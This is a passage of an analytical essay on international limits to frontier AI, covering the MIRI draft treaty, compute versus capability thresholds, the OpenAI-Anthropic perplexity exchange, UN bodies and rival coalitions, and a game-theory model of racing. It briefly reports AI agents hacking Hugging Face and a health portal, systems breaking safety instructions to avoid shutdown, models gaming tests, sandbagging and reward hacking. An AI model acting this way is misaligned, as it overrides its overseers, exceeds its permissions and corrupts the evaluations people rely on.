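Better algorithms would soon upset this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After t years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only

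10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

In a little over four years, that would be 10²², or one week's work for the same 16 chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. Because of such progress, the draft also restricts research into more capable general AI and research that would help people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is unfortunately necessary here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

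An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus. It would appoint the director of a technical body that maintains the thresholds, the register and the list of approved techniques. In an emergency the director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the offending project. That wording could allow sabotage, and perhaps force. The draft therefore partly resembles the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, but under the draft, states would agree in advance on what counts as a violation and try to settle disputes first.

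Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for any of these limits, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter duties as support grows. Arms control has usually developed this way, but a gradual approach is hard to reconcile with their warning that delay makes a halt harder to enforce.

Some of that delay has already happened. In the conference paper, Scher and colleagues write that a halt must come before AI can substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown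 calls*, METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself and ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. But if the estimate is roughly right, the 2025 draft is already too permissive in one respect, because it would let companies keep running powerful models on monitored chips, and those models could help with research the draft forbids.

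### What members would lose

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and financial markets, create some openings for authoritarian abuse, risk leaks of sensitive information and give up the American lead.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. Washington would still be giving up an advantage it considers decisive, since Chinese companies could keep working towards the cap while American ones could not move beyond it. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States and would have to let American inspectors approve training runs on Chinese soil.

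The risk of leaks comes mainly from those inspections. Before any run between the two thresholds, a developer would have to disclose all its training code and data. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, but they would remember what they had read. The damage might be smaller than it sounds, because these runs could use only approved techniques and the most valuable kind of training would have stopped. The chip register seems more dangerous to members, since it would show a rival where every large cluster was. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that governments could more easily disable chips gathered in known places, but a defence ministry would see that as a vulnerability.

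Albert Wenger, an American investor, is more optimistic about the economics. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, he argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do, so a slowdown would let AI companies' revenue catch up with their spending, though he still expects a stock market correction. Wenger would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may build, a much simpler rule than MIRI's. However, METR's finding suggests that developers can speed up a great deal without a matching increase in compute, so this limit might delay superintelligence by less than he hopes.

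### Red lines

A narrower kind of limit would prohibit a few capabilities or uses and leave the rest of AI development alone. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other prominent people launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026. The call did not specify what to prohibit, but its organisers suggested options such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and AI systems copying or improving themselves without approval, which scientists had already opposed in Beijing in 2024. By early December 2026, no general agreement of this kind was close.

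A state that accepted red lines would give up much less than under the MIRI draft. It would keep its chips, its companies and its lead, and would renounce only things it probably considers reckless or claims not to want. In return, it would get a similar promise from its rivals and clear grounds for complaint if they broke it. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was close to such a red line.

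Prohibited uses and prohibited capabilities raise different problems. A government can obey a ban on putting AI in charge of its missiles by choosing not to do it, but a developer may not know that a model can copy itself until the model exists. OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, and even with a rule against unauthorised hacking, it would not have known beforehand which training run or safety exercise to cancel. To prevent a dangerous capability, governments would need an earlier warning sign, such as the size of a training run or a weaker form of the same ability. Red lines on capability therefore still require thresholds, although these could be higher and more specific than MIRI's.

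### A joint project

States could also build advanced AI together. In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed the strictest version, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the world's only project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area). A global cap on compute would prevent anyone else from developing it. Researchers from many countries would work in a highly secure facility to learn how to control powerful systems, and the consortium would share the benefits of those it found safe.

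Under this plan, the United States and China would give up their national frontier projects entirely. In return, they would receive a share in the results, a say over what the consortium builds and assurance that no rival is building something stronger. This is a poor deal for the leaders unless they greatly fear the alternative, but a very good one for countries without a frontier developer, which would gain a share of a technology they could not have built. The relative-gains problem would also recur inside the consortium, where every member would worry about what the others' scientists might take home and who would control the site in a crisis.

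Looser versions of an international project resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, and leave national projects in place. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an international project could provide computing power for research, or concentrate on public goods such as medicine and clean energy. Lewis Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), describe a laboratory for safety research with its own computing power and access to companies' models. Members would contribute money, scientists and perhaps some secrets, and share the resulting safety methods. The laboratory would not protect them from a race, because it could not stop anyone else from racing. Ho and colleagues also doubt that sharing frontier models would help poor communities more than other development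 projects, since lack of access is only one of many obstacles.

By contrast, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines a national project in which the US government takes over frontier development, with a board that can halt work and a team that develops ways to verify international agreements. This would keep the US in the lead and might make development more careful. But however good the project's internal safeguards were, the Chinese government would see only a secret US programme to reach AGI first.

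Scher and colleagues reject an immediate joint project because no researchers, whoever employs them, yet know how to align superintelligence with human values. They mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" as one possible condition for ending the halt they propose. MIRI's plan and a later joint project could therefore be two stages of the same policy.

### What to count

Compute is a practical basis for a limit because developers can estimate it before training starts, and inspectors can count chips and hours without judging how capable a model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

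A fixed compute threshold covers fewer and fewer advanced models over time. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level, some far below, according to figures from the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. A regulator still using that threshold would have missed models more capable than any that existed when Biden signed the order.

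Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they come late and are imprecise. METR rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The plausible range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). A treaty limit of 24 hours would have been useless in that case. A more basic objection is that no existing measure has equal units, as a thermometer does, so a ten-point rise on a benchmark may be a small or a large gain in capability (Lewis, 2026, *General capability*).

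Developers can also cheat on tests by training a model on similar questions, or by disabling an ability and restoring it afterwards. Models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a good result may not show how they will behave later. A laboratory trying to stay under a treaty limit would also have an incentive to score low, whereas most benchmarks assume that developers want a high score.

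### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If it gave the correct token a probability pᵢ at each of N steps, its average error, called the loss, is

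L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Perplexity is the exponential of L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as this error falls, though nobody knows in advance which will appear at which level. The loss was about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason usefully in writing. Below 0.8, powerful skills in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged. He wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor their models better.

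A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because it still applies when a better algorithm lets a company reach the same loss with a third of the computation. A METR researcher quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* preferred loss to compute alone for this reason.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader policy based on this idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They called for evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and for developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Companies, like states, hesitate to be the first to hold back, and Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety work "at a real competitive cost".

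Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. It does not change with reinforcement learning, the later stage when developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reported the comparison he made for OpenAI's models, using an index that combines many capability benchmarks.

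| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, yet their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years of progress separate them. This is strong evidence against using loss alone. Pachocki had already conceded the point, along with three other weaknesses listed in Mint's *Explained*: laboratories use different test data, loss does not correspond to any practical task, and nobody knows how low it can go.

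Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Anthropic's automated tests found somewhat less misbehaviour in its larger recent models than in its smaller ones, but he warned that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes those results harder to interpret.

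Kaplan would combine several measures: capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the company. He also suggests a waiting period before developers use a new model internally to build its successor. This rule doesn't require measuring intelligence, and it is directly relevant to the acceleration that METR described.

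The two companies agree on more than the exchange suggests. Altman and Brockman had said that perplexity should be used alongside other evaluations, and both companies want to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. But neither has proposed a numerical limit at which developers would have to stop. Pachocki set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify what developers must achieve before passing the limit or who would check, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), which cites Reuters.

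These proposals are for companies, and a treaty between rivals would have to rely less on trust. A workable compromise might use compute to decide which projects must report, and capability tests to decide what those projects may do next. MIRI's draft already does part of this, since inspectors would evaluate models in the monitored range and the technical body could then lower the thresholds.

### Entrenchment, world authority and holdouts

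Limits on AI could entrench the countries that lead when the limits begin. MIRI's cap would let other countries catch up technically, because the leaders must stop while others may advance to the same limit, but it would entrench the leaders' political power. Two states would hold the only guaranteed seats on the Council, and their inspectors would approve every sizeable training run in the world. States outside the agreement could not have large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies, and would leave it to negotiation whether other states join the Council. India or France might reasonably ask for a seat before signing. Letting other countries build more data centres than the two leaders, as Wenger suggests, would also make a limit easier for those countries to accept.

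The draft gives the technical body little independent power, so the fear of a world authority is partly misplaced. Washington could veto any of the body's decisions, which should answer some of the Trump administration's complaints about centralised control. But Beijing would have the same veto. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap has to keep falling to have the same effect, and a government that regretted signing could refuse to lower it. Either government could also refuse to raise the cap after research had made AI safer, leaving the other with no remedy except to withdraw.

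The danger of abuse at home is more serious. Governments would track researchers and centralise computing power, and an authoritarian state could use both against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument works only if someone would otherwise succeed in building a superintelligence that obeys them, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely. They argue more convincingly that narrow legal powers and checks by several countries could reduce abuse.

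The effect of a large state refusing to join depends on which state it is. An agreement needs both the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A refusal by Russia or India would be less damaging at first, because members would control most of the chip supply and could deny them chips. But the margin for error would be small. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so an outsider that obtained enough chips could become a serious competitor within a year.

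The coalition would then have to decide how far to go. Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and say that states must treat it accordingly. If the outsider had nuclear weapons, bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. Members convinced that superintelligence would kill everyone might accept that risk, but the outsider would know that those who had signed because of a 10 per cent chance probably would not.

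## The case for rules made by all states through the United Nations

MIRI's draft treaty would leave the main decisions to Washington and Beijing, and the planned incident channel connects only those two capitals. Other countries would depend on decisions they had no part in. The UN Secretary-General, the European Union and many smaller states argue that everyone who bears the risks of AI should help write the rules. *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in Shanghai in July 2026, says that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology, and that systems that cross borders need international standards.

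### What a deal between two rivals leaves out

One practical argument for including all states is that two governments bargaining in private could protect themselves and leave others exposed. For example, they could promise to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids but not other countries'. A channel between two other governments would also not have obliged anyone to tell the Australian government when an OpenAI agent breached the country's health portal.

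Enforcement also depends on other countries. A developer who dislikes the rules at home may be able to rent computing power abroad, from a profitable data centre whose government had no say in those rules and has little reason to enforce them.

The rest of the argument is about legitimacy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a February 2026 debate in which Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, asked for international frameworks that guarantee those countries a fair part in AI governance. Spain's representative said that AI creates an interdependence no state can manage alone. The EU is concerned about a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by its diplomatic service,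 the EEAS.

It is less clear how the UN could turn these views into law. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, can recommend a rule or open negotiations on a treaty, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Security Council can bind all states, and in 2004 it ordered them to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI would suit misuse by such groups, the danger on which rival governments agree most. But the United States and China could each veto it, and the Council's fifteen members would again be making law for every other state, which smaller countries already object to.

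### The Scientific Panel

So far the UN has created one body to supply evidence and another in which governments can discuss it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote that August, sets out their mandates. The first body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each. The Panel publishes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

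The United States had turned against the Panel by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members. It demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, as an Associated Press report in Newsday noted. The American representative said the Panel and the Dialogue overreached the UN's mandate, and told the UN not to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, but evidence from a UN body could give other governments grounds to demand rules, so the American fear makes more sense as a prediction of later regulation.

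The members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI wrote their first report in about six weeks. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) attributes 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 per cent to China. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and cited laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which good evidence of a danger may arrive too late for them to act on it.

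Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called these findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to accept them. At the same launch, which the United Nations transcribed as *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, a journalist asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. The US government had lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make its evidence less useful. Ressa said governments would do the prescribing in Geneva the following week.

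### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of up to two days a year at which governments, companies, scientists and campaigners compare policies. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments did not agree on common rules there, and the mandate did not require them to. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

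The meeting's only formal product was a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (UN ODET), lists four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging: AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks, the gaps in infrastructure and skills need sustained investment, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of these points is about testing powerful models or keeping control of them, although "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the four themes on the programme.

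The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This would be the first text from the process that states have to accept, not just two ambassadors. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after New York. The General Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact, from which both bodies come, and may decide whether they continue.

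### Capacity before safety

In the written submissions to the UN before the Geneva meeting, only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. In more than 500 submissions, contributors also asked for the process to continue after July, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

A rule that only restricts states and gives them nothing in return would probably struggle to win a majority at the UN, though the ranking doesn't mean that governments oppose security rules. The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty solved a similar problem with an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear technology and to help in using it. The nuclear powers also promised to pursue disarmament, and many other members complain that they have not done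 so. Developing countries would remember this if the leading AI powers asked them for restraint now in return for access later.

A security rule would be easiest to combine with support for AI capacity if governments want training for regulators and laboratories that can test models. Both would support the rule and cost the leading powers little. Cheap computing power would be harder to include, because a limit on training would have to cover every new large cluster, and the chips could strengthen a rival. Guterres is working on both kinds of capacity. He said in Shanghai that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity, that developing countries need computing power they can afford, and that he would soon propose a global fund for AI.

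### Hedging between Washington and Beijing

Few governments can wait for the UN, so in the meantime they join whatever the leading powers offer. China offers WAICO, a new intergovernmental body, and the United States offers Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 24 signatories of the Pax Silica declaration after ten joined in June 2026. The table combines those ten with the earlier participants named by Kazinform, Kazakhstan's state news agency, in *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*, and compares them with SESEC's count of WAICO members. It leaves out Taiwan, which endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement.

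| Region | Pax Silica signatories, June 2026 | WAICO signatories, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | None | 13 |
| Asia and the Middle East | India, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 16 |
| Europe | European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | 5 |
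| North America and Oceania | Australia, United States | None |

Only Kazakhstan appears on both lists. *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Astana Times, 2026) also names Qatar among WAICO's founders, which would put two countries on both lists, but SESEC's full list does not include Qatar.

The same minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed for Kazakhstan in Washington on 25 June and in Shanghai on 16 July. Kazakhstan hopes Pax Silica will bring investment and help it process its critical minerals at home, so that it can sell parts for batteries and semiconductors instead of raw ore. It wants influence through WAICO, and has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and a regional office. Madiyev told The Astana Times that countries now compete to shape international AI rules.

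Kazakhstan has long balanced its ties with larger powers, and it is now doing the same with AI. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, calls the country "a hedger" that leans towards China as insurance against Russia, and towards the United States, Europe, Turkey and others as insurance against both.

Hedging works only while the larger powers tolerate it. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning 35 governments that Pax Silica could be incompatible with rival initiatives, according to The Times of Central Asia. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." At the time, the department had not sent the letter and could still change it. If Washington did demand a choice, it would affect not only Kazakhstan but also countries such as Indonesia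 and Brazil, both founders of WAICO, which could no longer add an American partnership later.

Other governments spread their risks less visibly. El Salvador joined Pax Silica two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. Kenya helped found WAICO after joining South Korea and Britain in hosting diplomats to plan the UN's work on AI. Even close American partners are uneasy. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about access to American models after the government's action against Fable 5.

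Supporters of the UN see all this as a reason to have one forum where taking part offends neither the United States nor China. They are right that countries want such a forum, but attending requires so little of a government that it reveals almost nothing about which restraints that government would accept.

### Bletchley and Paris

Governments have also tried smaller meetings outside the UN. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit's most lasting result is a series of scientific assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest one, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser for it. Bengio chairs the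 assessments and co-chairs the UN Panel, which cites them repeatedly.

The agreement among governments did not last as well. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United Kingdom and the United States refused. A British government spokesperson said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. The Trump administration published no detailed explanation, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and cautioned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments.

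It would be hard to draft a common rule that satisfies all these objections. More detail on security might have persuaded Britain to join, but the Trump administration objects most to detailed international obligations.

### Military AI at the REAIM summits

In 2023 the Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as its main partner. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, shows that support grew at first and then fell. The 2026 figure comes from a later list, the *A Coruña Declaration* from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

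| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

In A Coruña, 85 states attended and only 35 signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The endorsers now include 14 of Pax Silica's signatories but only four members of WAICO: Georgia, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal. Russia, India and Israel are not among the endorsers either.

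The declaration's requests are very modest. It invites states to test military AI thoroughly, keep people accountable for decisions and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis (REAIM, 2026). States would share information on their policies voluntarily, "where consistent with national security". The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", unwilling to limit themselves while adversaries do not. The declaration bans no weapons, so this explanation is less convincing than it would be if states were refusing to give one up. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports a more convincing reason from delegates, which is that some governments hesitated to sign any joint agreement because relations between Washington and Europe were so uncertain.

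The drafters also left out the boldest proposal before them, a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk. The United States and China had accepted a similar principle a year earlier. They apparently find it easier to state such a principle to each other than to let non-nuclear states define it.

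### Speed, scope and the leading powers

Universal forums are slow. The General Assembly decided to create the Panel in September 2024, and the first report appeared 21 months later. The Panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, task length would have grown 8- to 38-fold in those 21 months. Ressa told journalists in July that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools.

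The delay comes mainly from governments, which meet for only two days a year. The Panel's scientists wrote their report in six weeks and may publish briefs whenever an issue becomes pressing. A standing committee of officials that could respond to each brief would therefore help more than a faster Panel.

The exclusion of military AI is more damaging, because many states' strongest reasons for refusing common rules are military. The 2025 resolution limits both UN bodies to the non-military domain, and a separate 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI, but the same advanced model can have both civilian and military uses. The Panel describes how Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, but it is not allowed to assess what an army would do with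 the same ability. Supporters can answer that the major powers might never have let the 2025 resolution pass without this limit, and that the Netherlands and South Korea have taken REAIM's ideas to the Assembly through separate resolutions on military AI. Still, no UN body has the job of studying civilian and military AI together.

The leading powers have also committed themselves to little. The United States opposes the process. China voted for the Panel and urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue", which requires nothing of Chinese developers. Tanner and colleagues report that experts doubted the General Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models. One expert thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Smaller forums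 have also struggled to keep both powers involved. Bletchley and REAIM began with the United States and China among fewer participants, but later meetings lost one or both of them.

Supporters reply that the UN can build shared evidence and political pressure before the leading powers are ready to accept rules. The argument about evidence is stronger. In 2024, Chinese officials reportedly suspected that American warnings about loss of control were a trap. They would find it harder to dismiss the same warning from a panel that includes two scientists from China and members from Russia and Iran. The Panel's members broadly agreed on its findings, though they did not each endorse every sentence. Governments that cannot test frontier models also gain a source of evidence that belongs to neither the United States nor China.

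International pressure has a mixed record. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, yet the United States used almost none for decades afterwards. But in 2024 it sent such mines to Ukraine, and the next year Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. Disapproval from other countries can restrain a government that has little need of a weapon, but it has much less effect once that government feels threatened. The American and Chinese governments already discuss AI in terms of threats to their security.

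Pressure is therefore more likely to get states to accept duties that demand little of them than limits on AI development. Incident reporting is a good candidate for a United Nations rule, because states could accept it without slowing their laboratories. If they agreed at the United Nations on what counts as a serious AI incident and who must be told about it, an alert about an escaped AI agent could go to the Australian government as well as the Chinese government.

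## When a common rule makes a state safer

A common rule can make even a purely selfish state safer, depending on how much the state gains by being ahead, how much it loses by being behind, and how much danger racing adds. Donald Trump and the MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty against superintelligence disagree about all three. A small model shows why their disagreement matters.

### An illustrative model

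Suppose each of two states can either race towards superintelligence or hold back under a common limit. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage. If there is a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control, each state loses 100, whoever caused it.

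When the danger is low, the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one state races and 10 per cent if both do. When the danger is high, the chances are 15 and 20 per cent. A state that races alone at low danger therefore has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5.

| What happens | Payoff at low danger | Payoff at high danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 0 | 0 |
| The state races alone | 5 | −5 |
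| Both states race | −10 | −20 |
| The state holds back and its rival races | −15 | −25 |

When the danger is low, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, a state scores 5 by racing and 0 by holding back; if the rival races, it scores −10 by racing and −15 by holding back. Both therefore race and score −10, although each would have scored 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and neither state can rely much on the other's bare promise to hold back.

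At high danger, a state that races alone loses 5, so it has no reason to break an agreement that its rival is keeping. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race too, because it loses 20 by racing and 25 by holding back. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so a treaty mainly has to reassure each state that the other will comply.

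The change comes when the chance of catastrophe from a single racer reaches 10 per cent, which is the gain from racing alone divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A government that thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as winning would be good reaches that point when it believes the chance is only 1 per cent.

Inspection can make a rule work even at low danger. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, and the rival then races too. Cheating is worth

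(1 − q) × 5 + q × (−10) = 5 − 15q

This is negative once q exceeds one third, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss many cheats. The risk to a state's reputation would also deter cheating, and Finke expects it to be the main reason to comply if states cannot shut down each other's chips. If a state that was caught lost another 5 in trust and trade, q would have to exceed only one quarter. But the result depends heavily on how much a state gains by racing alone. If it gained 100 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheats.

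The model leaves out private companies, which keep much of the profit from racing and would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It also leaves out other states. If a third country raced while the United States and China held back, both would suffer the loss that each had feared if the other raced.

Governments also disagree about how large the risk is. If one government believes the low estimates and another believes the high ones, the first will race regardless, and the second will race too because it knows the first will. The more sceptical government therefore determines the outcome, unless inspection is good enough to restrain it.

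Finally, the chances of catastrophe are fixed in the model, whereas Amodei wrote in November that AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because developers' choices change the odds. If safety research cut the danger from the high figures to the low ones, two states already racing would be better off, at −10 instead of −20. But two states that had been holding back on trust would now be tempted to race and could fall from 0 to −10, so better safety techniques make inspection more necessary.

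### What the published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a similar result at RAND, an American research institute. Two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to arrive gets A, the second gets B, and acceleration by either costs both of them c. If x is the chance that a country on the normal path still beats an accelerating rival, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

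(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if arriving first is worth 40 more than arriving second and x is 0.25, accelerating alone is worth an extra 10. Mutual caution becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 10.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. When racing is tempting, countries stay cautious only if caution has a large enough advantage in these interim returns to offset the temptation. In their formula, the required advantage grows ninefold when the chance of AGI arriving in a given round rises from 10 to 50 per cent. A limit is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, which is a good argument for negotiating early.

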